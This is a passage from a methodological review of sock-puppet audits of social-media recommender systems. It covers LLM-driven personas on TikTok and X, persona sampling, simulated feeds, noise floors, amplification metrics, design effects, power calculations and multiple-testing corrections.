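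The researchers call their language-model component a user interaction predictor. For each video, it collects the title, description, author, on-screen text and an automatic transcript. It passes these to GPT-4.1, which classifies the topic as the account's own, cooking or something else, and identifies the side taken. If the video matches, the account watches it in full, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise the account skips it after a second or two. As with the gaming and food bots, a fixed rule determines how the account responds to the model's classification.

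Pecher and colleagues tested the predictor on 350 videos they labelled by hand. It identified the topic correctly 95–98% of the time and the position 90–100% of the time, depending on the subject. Adding the transcripts improved accuracy by about 2% for topic and 6% for position. But the test videos came from searches with phrases such as "proof earth is flat", and a video with an obvious title is easier to classify than much of what appears in a feed.

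In September 2025, half of the 64 accounts first watched 25 cooking videos and 25 about their polarising topic. The other half watched only videos about their polarising topic. All the accounts then browsed the For You feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days and continued to like any cooking video that appeared.

When the accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, videos matching these interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but almost all of them were about cooking. Showing the accounts another 25 polarising videos after three days barely changed this.

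The accounts that had started with only a polarising topic, eight for each topic, gave more varied results. Over the 15 days they received 5,117 videos about US politics, 735 about flat-earth theory, 126 about vaccination and 6 about climate change. Politics remained more common than cooking throughout, but cooking gradually became dominant for the other three topics. An appendix gives lower counts, such as 3,010 for politics, but the order of the topics is the same.

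Pecher and colleagues interpret the decline of the three other topics as a neutralising effect and see signs of suppression over time. The behaviour policy could explain part of the decline more simply. The accounts liked every cooking video they encountered, and TikTok has far more cooking videos than flat-earth ones. Seeing more cooking videos led to more likes, which would lead TikTok to recommend still more of them. The researchers reply that vaccination and politics have hashtags of roughly similar popularity (about 22 million and 31 million uses) but fared very differently. But a hashtag's total use does not show how many new videos TikTok had to recommend that week. A group of accounts that skipped cooking videos would have helped to separate the two explanations.

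Accounts with one political position mostly received videos from their own side, in similar numbers for both sides. In January 2026, the four accounts that liked both sides received mainly left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. Pecher and colleagues note that political events at the time may have caused this. Four accounts and nine days of browsing are not enough to distinguish a lasting preference from a temporary effect of the news.

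GPT-4.1 both steered the accounts and counted the results, so one kind of error can lower the count twice. If it fails to recognise some kind of vaccine video, the account skips those videos, TikTok may recommend fewer of them, and the final count leaves out any that do appear. False positives also matter, because they were the only topic errors in the test and a few could make up much of a count as small as six.

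### One persona, different visible signals

In the most elaborate policy, the language model also chooses the action. Morosini and colleagues used this approach on X from US election day, 5 November 2024, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic details from US Census data with one of the Pew Research Center's political types. One persona was a white Hispanic man aged 30 to 49 in Arizona, with an associate's degree and the politics of Pew's "Ambivalent Right".

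OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded by newer models, played each persona. It first chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. For each post in the feed, it then received the persona, the post's text and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, four in the algorithmic For You feed and four in the chronological Following feed.

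Morosini and colleagues planned to keep each user's behaviour policy fixed while changing one thing the platform could see about that user. Each persona would have 80 accounts, all with the same prompt. Twenty had signals that matched the persona, and the other three groups of 20 each changed one signal. GPT-4o played the same man from Arizona in all four of his groups, but one group had an internet address in Texas, another had a birth date that made the user at least 65, and another had a woman's name.

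They call the quantity they want to measure the policy-conditional signal response:

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. S is the visible signal, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it, such as stated ages of 65 and 35. The behaviour policy π is the same in both terms, and E is the average over all the ways the feed could develop. If 6% of the posts shown to the 65-year-old accounts are toxic, and 5% of those shown to the 35-year-old accounts, Δ is one percentage point.

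Accounts that follow the same fixed policy can still take different actions. If X shows different posts to the accounts with an older birth date, GPT-4o will react to different posts, and the accounts' histories will diverge. The formula includes this knock-on effect, so it measures the total difference that a signal makes over time, which is what a user would experience, rather than X's immediate response to a birth date.

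Verification failures at sign-up reduced the experiment from its headline number of 1,120 accounts to 826, or from 20 to about 15 for each persona and condition. These accounts logged 243,259 posts and actions, about 25 per account per active day. GPT-4o read the replies to 57.1% of posts, ignored 37.1% and liked 5.8%. It followed only 13 authors in the whole experiment. GPT-4o was prompted to respond to at least one post in five, but it judged each post separately with no memory of the previous ones, so it could not track its response rate.

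### What X showed the accounts

Morosini and colleagues first measured how much more often each kind of post appeared in the For You feed than in the Following feed. They used a separate program to detect toxicity and another language model, gpt-oss-20b, to label political and polarising posts, so that the model steering the accounts did not also classify the posts.

| Kind of post | Share of the Following feed | Amplification in For You | 95% interval |
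|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

The intervals for left-leaning posts and widely followed authors include zero, so the study did not establish amplification or suppression of either. The large percentage increase for toxic posts was from a small base, with their share of the feed rising from 3.9% to about 5.4%. Political posts had a smaller percentage increase but gained more percentage points, rising from 38% to about 43%.

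The averages obscure large differences between left- and right-leaning personas. X amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning personas, but the estimate for right-leaning personas was −4.0% and not significant. X amplified right-leaning posts by a similar amount for both groups (22.3% and 24.5%). It reduced left-leaning posts by 17.0% for right-leaning personas but had no significant effect on those posts for left-leaning personas. These comparisons rest on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, so one unusual persona could considerably affect the results.

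Changing a demographic signal had little average effect. The researchers tested three signals against six outcomes. An older stated age increased the gap in toxic posts between the two feeds by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the gap in polarising posts by 1.60 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the 18 tests. Gender had no significant effect on any outcome. X never asked for the users' gender and could only infer it from their names, so it may ignore gender or may not have detected the change.

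An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions, so Morosini and colleagues tested each persona separately. Fourteen personas, three signals and six outcomes gave 252 estimates, of which 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each of the six outcomes, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The researchers conclude that X responds to demographic signals, but that the direction depends on the user.

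This is evidence of some response, but it does not show which of the 26 estimates are real, and about half could be false alarms. The estimates are also not independent, because each persona's three changed groups share one comparison group. If that group happened to receive unusual posts, all three comparisons would shift together. The number of significant results can therefore be further from 13 by chance than in 252 separate experiments. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory and put more weight on the joint tests than on any single estimate.

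### Whether the language model's biases cancel

GPT-4o may react to posts differently from the person it is playing. Morosini and colleagues argue that this does not bias the demographic comparison, because any additive bias cancels when they compare accounts with the same persona. Suppose GPT-4o opens too many political posts, which adds five percentage points to the political share of the feed regardless of the age given to X. If the shares for two ages would otherwise have been 40% and 38%, the measured shares would be 45% and 43%, which still differ by two points.

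The bias does not cancel out if its effect varies with age. For example, X might use age only for people who engage heavily with politics. A persona that engages more than the real person does would then produce an age difference that the real person would never experience, and subtraction would not remove it.

The study's main demographic finding makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that X responds differently to GPT-4o's imitation of a person than it would to that person. If X responds to the same signal differently for different personas, its response probably depends on how an account behaves. The experiment can still establish how X treats GPT-4o playing a given persona at two stated ages, but extending the result to people requires separate evidence that the agents behave like them.

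The biases do not cancel in the amplification results, which compare two feeds for the same account, because the account's behaviour affects each feed differently. X can adjust the For You feed to every like and opened reply, while the Following feed stays chronological. If GPT-4o opened the replies under hostile posts from the other side and X treated this as interest, the left-leaning personas would have received more toxic posts. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's habits may have influenced the level of amplification.

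Results from each account's first day suggest that those habits do not explain all of the amplification. On that day, before the accounts had built up much history, amplification was already 29.8% for right-leaning posts and 37.9% for toxic posts. Right-leaning amplification fell to 24.2% over the first week and stayed near that level. However, GPT-4o had already chosen whom the accounts would follow, so it influenced even the first day's results.

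The model's habits could also bias the results in either direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that language models trained to be agreeable and safe often move towards consensus in simulated social media discussions, where real users would keep arguing. A model with that tendency might avoid hostile posts and make X look less toxic than it is for real users. But GPT-4o opened the replies to more than half of all posts, which could have had the opposite effect.

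Running the same accounts under a different policy could show whether GPT-4o's reactions affected the results. The closest comparison is with Ye and colleagues' passive accounts, which used X during some of the same weeks as Morosini and colleagues' personas. Both studies found signs of a default tilt to the right, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's reactions created it. Their findings differ for partisan users. Ye and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts saw more of their own side and less of the other, while Morosini and colleagues found that left-leaning personas saw more right-leaning posts and no more left-leaning ones. This may be because the accounts behaved differently, or because one study used politically balanced accounts as its baseline and the other used each account's own chronological feed.

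## Making the accounts resemble real users

Sock-puppet accounts need to resemble real users when researchers want to say how often something happens and to whom. A handful of accounts might represent a type of user, the platform's whole population or only themselves, depending on how the researchers chose the personas, follow lists, session lengths and locations. The accounts don't need to resemble anyone to disprove a claim that something never happens. For example, if a company says it never shows gambling adverts to minors, one such advert shown to an account with a stated age of 16 is enough to disprove the claim.

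### Choosing whom to imitate

One approach is to model the accounts on a few recognisable characters. *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes an audit of Google News in which Haim and colleagues used four such characters: an elderly conservative widow, a middle-class father in his fifties, a career-minded single man of 40 and a wealthy marketing manager of 30. Haim and colleagues based them on a classification of media users and found only small differences in the recommended news. The characters differed in age, sex, wealth and outlook at once, so a large difference would have been hard to attribute to any one of these.

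Bandy and Diakopoulos modeled the puppets in their Twitter audit on real users. They used software to sort a large network of Twitter users into eight communities, then created one puppet per community and had it follow the same accounts as a representative member. A copied follow list preserves mixtures of interests that a researcher would be unlikely to invent, but it doesn't reproduce the original user's past likes or years on the platform.

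Over a month in early 2020, the share of tweets with external links averaged 51% in the puppets' chronological timelines and less than 20% in their algorithmic ones. A later Towards Data Science article, *How we Audited Twitter's Timeline Curation Algorithm*, reports that all eight puppets showed the main effects, but acknowledges that eight accounts cannot capture "macro-level patterns on Twitter".

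Eight matching results, even from a random sample of users, would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 31% of users experiencing no such effect or the opposite one. These eight were not a random sample, since large and small communities each got one puppet.

Researchers can also draw personas at random from population statistics, as Morosini and colleagues did with census and survey data for their 14 personas on X. With only 14 draws, a group that makes up 7% of users has about a 36% chance of being left out. The researchers also drew locations only from cities with more than 50,000 people, which excluded small towns.

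*D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes two ways to assign user profiles to accounts. If researchers can run only a few accounts, they should spread them evenly across the combinations of interest, gender, age and place, with more than one account for each combination. If they can run many, they can draw profiles at random from a realistic distribution. An even spread is good for comparing groups, but the average across all its accounts does not represent any real population.

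The institute's audit of advertising to minors fell short of this advice. It used eight accounts to cover four interests, with one minor's account and one adult's account for each interest.

Researchers also have to control for traits they are not studying. KInIT suggests either making them neutral, for example with gender-neutral names, or running enough accounts for their effects to average out. Holding a trait fixed takes fewer accounts than averaging out its effects, but it narrows the finding. All 68 accounts in the audit of polarising topics had stated ages of 18 to 24, so the results may not apply to older users.

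### Testing audit settings on a simulated Twitter

Even with a good persona, researchers have to decide how many accounts a puppet follows and how far it scrolls. To test how these choices affect an audit's results, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024, *Auditing the audits*) built a simulated Twitter and ran the same audit repeatedly with different settings.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti started with data donated by volunteers, who installed a browser extension called Horus. It recorded 16.7 million appearances of tweets on their screens, along with 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. The researchers used these records to train models that predict whether a given user will like or retweet a given tweet.

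They then simulated timelines for 6,363 real accounts that were active in French politics, using tweets from the first half of March 2023. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days. At each login, the program gathered what the accounts the user followed had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours. It arranged these tweets in two ways, newest first and by predicted engagement:

score = P(like) + P(retweet)

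A tweet with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a retweet would score 0.05 and rank above a newer tweet that scored 0.02.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first varied the number of accounts followed. They compared users who followed 10 to 100 accounts with users whose follow counts matched the real distribution:

| Accounts followed | Median tweet age, chronological feed | Median tweet age, engagement-ranked feed | Gap |
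|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Realistic numbers | 47 minutes | 4.52 hours | 3.7 hours |

A chronological feed can fill a session with tweets from the past hour or so for someone who follows a thousand accounts, but it has to go back much further for someone who follows fifty. The engagement-ranked feed picks from the whole 18 hours in both cases, so the median age of its tweets hardly changes. An audit with short follow lists would find only about half the real age gap between the two feeds.

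Audit accounts often follow only a short list of other accounts. The partisan accounts that Ye and colleagues ran on X each followed ten media outlets and four politicians or party accounts. By contrast, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts and a third follow more than a thousand.

Duskin and colleagues came closer to realistic follow counts by having each puppet follow six more accounts twice a day, or about 360 a month. This gave them less control over what kind of user each puppet became. Every puppet started by following one Democratic or Republican candidate, but eight of the 18 that produced complete data ended up following a politically mixed set of accounts.

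Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured the variety of authors in each feed using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally frequent authors that would give the same variety. With realistic settings, perplexity was 29.8% lower in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one.

The paper is inconsistent about how short follow lists affect this second gap. It says at one point that puppets with few follows may overestimate the difference in author variety. But the ratio of engagement-ranked to chronological perplexity fell as follow counts rose (a correlation of −0.30), so the gap widened. The paper's discussion also describes larger differences between the feeds for users who follow more accounts. Short lists therefore probably understate both gaps.

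Short sessions have the opposite effect. When the simulated users read only ten tweets, the gap in author variety was 40.0% instead of 29.8%. The age gap was also larger, at about 244 minutes compared with 204 minutes for 50-tweet sessions. A puppet with a short follow list and short sessions has errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets. About a quarter of sessions had 15 tweets or fewer, and slightly more than a quarter had at least 50. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published the full distribution so that auditors can draw a different length for each session. Earlier audits by Bandy and Diakopoulos and by Duskin and colleagues collected 50 tweets every time. The institute's TikTok puppets browsed for an hour a day because the average user spends about 59 minutes there. This matches the average but not the variation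 between people or the way they divide their time.

The choice of measure can even reverse a finding. Among far-left users, engagement ranking increased the number of times that tweets by members of parliament from the far-left party LFI appeared by 34.4%, but reduced the number of users who saw at least one such tweet by 9.7%. An auditor who reported only one of these figures could conclude that the ranking promoted LFI or that it held the party back, depending on the figure.

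These numbers come from a simulation, so the directions of the errors are more likely to carry over to a real platform than their sizes. The session lengths come from volunteers on desktop computers, and less politically active people may follow fewer accounts. Unlike X's For You feed, the simulated feeds showed only posts from accounts the user followed and did not adapt to earlier sessions.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

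Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same simulation to examine political amplification. Across all users, tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6% more often in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one, and right-wing politicians generally gained more than left-wing ones. Twitter's own experiment had found a similar advantage for the right in most countries.

The results changed when the researchers divided the users by their politics. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 30.8% fewer from members of the centrist party LREM. The ranking generally showed users more tweets from politicians they already agreed with. Averaged across all users, it appeared to favour the right, although nothing in the scoring formula does so.

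Twitter's result could have arisen in the same way, although a simulation cannot show that it did. This explanation does not fit Morosini and colleagues' later results from X well, because X amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. Their pooled figure for the amplification of toxic posts does illustrate the danger of averaging. Nearly all of the amplification occurred in the feeds of left-leaning personas, so a different mix of personas would have changed the figure considerably.

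Dividing users into left and right may still be too crude. In the simulation, far-left users also saw up to 102.4% more tweets from some far-right politicians. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could explain this only after adding a second political scale, hostility to elites, on which the far-left users and these politicians were close together. An auditor whose personas differ only from left to right would see the effect but could not explain it.

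### Device, language and place

A puppet's device and location can also make it unlike the people it represents. Kaplan and colleagues point out that earlier TikTok audits mainly used the website, although TikTok is best known as a phone app. Many auditors change a puppet's apparent location with proxies, which pass its traffic through a computer somewhere else. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* used rented American residential IP addresses and checked that the browser did not reveal its real location.

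*Empire Amplifier*, the study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its puppets on machines inside the country. It grew out of eight months of fieldwork with 15 Kyrgyz families in the capital, Bishkek. Parents there feared that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian.

The team used local machines to compare Bishkek, where many people speak Russian, with Kochkor, a village where few do. They opened YouTube's homepage 232 times in each place with a fresh puppet and recorded the first six recommendations. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek, while Russian videos were slightly more common than Kyrgyz ones in Kochkor. Neither language's share differed significantly between the two places.

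YouTube did not appear to adapt to the language of the village. It may have detected only the country from the connection, or it may have detected the village without using that information. The team did not run the same test through proxies, so the study cannot show whether proxies would have given a different result. But the local connections gave the puppets genuine locations and let the team compare the village with the capital.

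The families' knowledge shaped the study more than their connections did. The research questions came out of conversations among the American and Kyrgyz researchers, their Kyrgyz assistants and the families. For search queries, the team took popular terms from Google Trends, including 59 that Google classed as children's interests. They then compared these terms with searches they had seen families make and with the search histories on the families' devices, which confirmed 35 of the 59. The team used the families' searches to check the list rather than replace it, because the families had joined through personal contacts and might not be typical.

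Most of the children's terms were in Russian, which would itself produce Russian results, so the researchers translated every term and ran equal numbers of searches in each language. Compared with adult terms, children's terms still had about 1.5 times the odds of returning a Russian video and roughly an eighth of the odds of returning a Kyrgyz one.

Researchers who spoke Russian and Kyrgyz also noticed that some words, such as the Cyrillic spellings of "TikTok" and "Minecraft", are the same in both languages. For these searches, the odds of a Russian result were 4.8 times those of a Kyrgyz one. A child who types "Minecraft" therefore gets mostly Russian videos, even if they want Kyrgyz ones.

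The fieldwork also showed that many families shared phones and televisions, which challenges the usual assumption that one account stands for one person. The team first simulated children with their own devices. After watching ten Kyrgyz children's videos, these puppets at first received mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but after eight steps of browsing they saw more English videos than Kyrgyz ones. The team then had puppets watch ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's videos, as if a parent had handed over a phone. Kyrgyz remained more common than Russian or English throughout. Parents can therefore try sharing a device, an option that an audit with separate puppets for adults and children would have missed.

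Labelling also depended on local knowledge. Students in Bishkek identified the languages in 10,741 videos by hand because no publicly available software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. The puppets were still unrealistic in some ways. They used YouTube's website without a Google account, while children often watched on phones and televisions.

When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected YouTube to favour French, the former colonial language, but it most often recommended recitations from the Quran. The software worked in Algeria, but the question it was built to answer did not fit the new setting, and the researchers concluded that they could not interpret the result without knowing more about local concerns.

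### From three personas to a population estimate

Suppose an audit measures how much an algorithmic feed changes the share of political posts compared with a chronological feed. It uses three personas with 20 accounts each. All the numbers here are invented:

| Persona | Change in political posts | Share of users | Posts seen per user per day | Share of all posts seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows politics closely | +8 points | 15% | 120 | 40% |
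| Follows politics casually | +2 points | 25% | 60 | 33.3% |
| Avoids politics | −1 point | 60% | 20 | 26.7% |

The plain average of the three results is +3 points, but it treats the three groups as equally large. To estimate the effect on the average user, the researcher multiplies each result by that group's share of users and adds the products:

0.15 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.60 × (−1) = 1.1 points

The researcher might instead want to know the effect on the average post that people see. People who follow politics closely scroll much more, so they count for more:

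0.40 × 8 + 0.333 × 2 + 0.267 × (−1) = 3.6 points

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. Neither reveals that the feed shows less politics to most users, so the researcher should also report the three separate results.

The weights also affect the uncertainty. If each persona's result has a standard error of one point, the standard error of the estimate for the average user is

√(0.15² + 0.25² + 0.60²) = 0.67 points

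The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.4 points, so the audit has not shown that the average effect differs from zero. Dividing the 60 accounts in proportion to group size, as 9, 15 and 36, would reduce the standard error to about 0.58, but it would leave only nine accounts for people who follow politics closely, making the estimate for that group less precise.

The calculation assumes that every user belongs to exactly one group and that the researcher knows each group's size. Only the platform has full information about who its users are, as AlgorithmWatch notes, so outsiders usually rely on surveys. A survey of the whole country would give the wrong weights if people who avoid politics also tend to avoid the platform.

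The calculation also assumes that each persona's result equals the average for the real people in its group, and the standard error does not account for errors in that assumption. If the feed adds one point of politics instead of removing one for people who avoid the subject, the estimate for the average user rises from 1.1 to 2.3 points. Running more accounts with the same persona would not reveal the mistake.

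## Telling personalisation apart from noise

Two accounts with the same settings and behaviour still receive different feeds, so a gap between a 16-year-old's feed and a 21-year-old's may have nothing to do with age. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman ran pairs of identical accounts that scrolled without reacting to anything. Within a pair, 66–70% of the posts differed, depending on how far the accounts scrolled. An auditor has to measure this background variation, or noise, before attributing a difference to personalisation, and running more accounts helps with that.

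### Where the noise comes from

Most of the standard controls come from early research on search engines. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) extended a 2013 conference paper that had tested Google, and identified several reasons why identical searches return different results. Recommender feeds also add randomness deliberately. TikTok, for example, says it mixes in other kinds of content to break up repetitive patterns.

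| Cause of noise | Control |
|---|---|
| New content appears between two visits | Run the accounts at the same moment |
| Data centres hold slightly different versions | Send every request to the same server address |
| The platform infers location from the internet address | Connect all accounts through one network or region |
| An earlier query or video affects later results | Wait between queries, or start with a fresh profile |
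| The platform tests a change on some users | Run duplicate accounts and repeat with new ones |
| The recommender adds random items | Run duplicate accounts and repeat with new ones |

The effect of an earlier query on a later one is called carry-over. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from a Boston connection for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, and the second set of results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. To find out how long this effect lasts, they entered two queries in one browser and only the second query in another, varying the wait between the queries. With waits under ten minutes, the browsers shared an average of seven results in ten. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they left 11 minutes between searches in their later experiments.

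Waiting does not work for a feed that draws on an account's whole history, so auditors use new accounts or try to erase the old history, as Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) did for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They ran 35 accounts at once for each topic, all from one Amazon data-centre region in Ohio, and gave each account its own internet address so that YouTube would not see them all at one address. Auditors who rent addresses should check where they are located, because Mosnar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that some of their proxies were not in the country the provider had stated.

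### Measuring the noise floor

Even with these precautions, some noise remains. Hannák and colleagues measured it by including a duplicate of one account in each experiment. To test whether Google responds to gender, they created a male account, a female account, an account marked "other" and a second female account. The difference between the two female accounts' results is the noise floor, and a difference between the male and female accounts' results counts as personalisation only if it exceeds that floor.

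They also recruited 300 people to run searches through their server, which sent each query from two fresh accounts at the same moment. The volunteers' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. In the experiments with constructed accounts, only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, not age, gender or search history.

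A control account can also prevent an auditor from misreading a change over time. Liu and colleagues trained YouTube accounts on a political or religious topic and then tested ways to remove that topic from their recommendations. In accounts trained on left-wing politics, the topic's share of the homepage rose from 24% to 28% after the accounts disliked the videos they had watched. It rose more, from 20% to 34%, in control accounts that only refreshed the page. Without the controls, disliking would seem to have backfired.

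One duplicate account may not be enough, since the platform could have put it in a test group without the others. Repeating the whole comparison with new accounts reduces this risk. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 separate experiments, in which accounts viewed about 394,000 videos.

### Overlap, ratio and difference

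The usual measure of how similar two feeds are is the Jaccard index, which is one minus the Jaccard distance that Yan and Wu used for comments:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two feeds of 100 videos have 40 in common, they contain 160 distinct videos, and the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25.

The overlap index ignores order. When Hannák and colleagues ran the same Google searches from two identical browsers, the results had an average overlap of 0.998, but Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists put every pair of items in the same order, was only 0.88. An auditor therefore needs a separate noise floor for order.

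The result also depends on what counts as a match. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos and found an average similarity of 10% between two identical TikTok accounts. The 35% overlap that Boeker and Urman had reported was for identical posts. The two figures are therefore not comparable, although Mosnar and colleagues compared them and inferred that recommendations had become more diverse.

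Overlap does not show which kind of content increased. For that, auditors compare the content's share of the algorithmic feed, p₁, with its share of a baseline feed, p₀:

amplification ratio = (p₁ / p₀ − 1) × 100%

difference = p₁ − p₀

Suppose political posts make up 10% of the baseline feed and 12% of the algorithmic feed. The amplification ratio is +20%, and the difference is 2 percentage points. Someone who reads 50 posts a day would see one extra political post a day. A rise from 1% to 1.2% is also +20%, but it adds only one post every ten days. Reporting both measures, along with the baseline, avoids confusing the two cases.

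The ratio became common after Huszár and colleagues used it in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which reports Twitter's internal experiment. They compared how many users a set of tweets reached with and without the algorithm, whereas outside audits usually compare proportions of posts.

Ye and colleagues changed the formula. They scored each author by appearances per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top, and added 1 to both scores before dividing. This avoids division by zero but shrinks the ratio for rarely seen authors. An author with scores of 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds gets +50% instead of +100%, while one with scores of 20 and 10 gets +91%.

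*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) instead subtracts the number of an author's tweets in chronological timelines from the number in algorithmic ones. By this measure, an author who goes from 100 appearances to 150 is more amplified than one who goes from 1 to 30, whereas the ratio would rank the second author higher.

### Why thousands of posts are not thousands of observations

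An audit with 20 accounts may record 10,000 posts, but the posts in one account's feed are not independent evidence because they depend on the same history. If TikTok happens to show an account several gaming videos early on and the account likes them, hundreds of later recommendations may lean towards gaming.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, showed how badly treating repeated readings as independent can mislead. To test whether TikTok suppresses one side of a dispute, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos by 67 political accounts every hour, without using sock puppets. When they treated tens of thousands of these readings as independent, the sides differed with p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. The gap disappeared when they reduced each account to a single value.

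The method could detect some effects, since at account level it still found a difference in how often viewers reacted to videos. Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out moderate or large suppression but not a small effect.

Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of posts per account, and ρ measures how much more alike two posts from the same account are than two posts from different accounts. Dividing the total number of posts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

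The gaming bots that Baumann and colleagues ran on TikTok provide real numbers. Six of their runs saw 14,776 videos, of which about 60% were about gaming. If the videos were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 14,776) = 0.4 percentage points

The shares in the six runs were 53.0%, 55.2%, 55.0%, 66.0%, 64.8% and 63.7%. Their standard deviation is 5.8 points, so their average has a standard error of 5.8/√6, or 2.4 points. The design effect is the square of the ratio between this standard error and the one calculated by treating all the videos as independent, which comes to about 35. The 14,776 videos therefore carry about as much information as 430 independent ones, and the 95% interval is roughly ±6 points instead of ±0.8. With about 2,460 videos per run, a correlation (ρ) of only 0.014 between videos in the same run is enough to produce this design effect.

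Posts can be related in other ways too. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares replies in an AI-agent community with replies in a human one. Most accounts wrote only one or two of the replies, but allowing for replies from the same account still raised the standard error of the comparison from 0.221 to 0.288. Allowing for replies in the same thread raised it to 0.355. In a sock-puppet audit, a viral post that reaches many puppets on the same day creates a similar link between accounts.

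The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per account and compare those. Ye and colleagues did this when they tested whether X amplified particular authors. Another option is a statistical model that gives each account its own average. Duskin and colleagues used such a model for their Twitter audit, with 1,728 observations from 18 accounts, 48 sessions and two feeds. They compared each account's algorithmic feed with its own chronological feed, so lasting differences between accounts could not create a false gap between the feeds.

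### How many accounts an audit needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor comparing two equal groups needs approximately

accounts per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between accounts and d is the difference to detect. If accounts vary as much as the six gaming runs did (s = 5.8 points), detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 22 accounts per group. Detecting 2 points takes about 133.

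Even with an unlimited number of videos per account, longer runs would reduce s only from 5.8 to about 5.7, because almost all of the variation is between accounts. Synchronised runs might reduce it more, since the gaming runs started on three different dates in June 2024 and week-to-week changes on TikTok may have caused some of the spread. An estimate of s from six accounts is rough, so an auditor planning a large study would want a bigger pilot.

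### Testing many things at once

Auditors often test many topics, signals and outcomes. At the 5% significance level, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false positive if none of the effects tested for exist.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first of k values with 0.05/k, the second with 2 × 0.05/k and so on. All results up to the last one that meets its threshold count as significant.

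Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first result is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.

Ye and colleagues tested the 50 most recommended authors for each political side at the 5% level. If X treated all of them neutrally, about five of the 100 would still look significant, so the results for individual authors are less reliable than the overall pattern.

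Liu and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. They tested seven strategies on four topics and two kinds of YouTube page, or 56 combinations, with five accounts for each strategy and topic. Even if all five accounts improve, an exact one-sided test gives p = 1/32, or 0.03, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for 56 tests. But more than half of the 28 homepage comparisons were significant, when chance would produce one or two. Clicking "Not interested" cut unwanted homepage recommendations by an average of 88%, and the reduction was significant for all four topics.

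These corrections do not fix the problem of related posts. Ibrahim and Girmay's misleading p-value easily survived one.

### Cloning a TikTok account

Chance also affects the training phase. Two accounts trained on cooking are shown different videos, watch different ones and start the measurement phase with different histories. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to give several TikTok accounts the same history, so they could test whether users can get rid of a topic they no longer want.

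Researchers recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched and skipped videos. They then altered the messages to look as if they came from a new account, which had watched nothing, and sent them to TikTok. TikTok rejects messages without a valid signature, so the researchers signed the altered messages by running the app's own code on a simulated phone.

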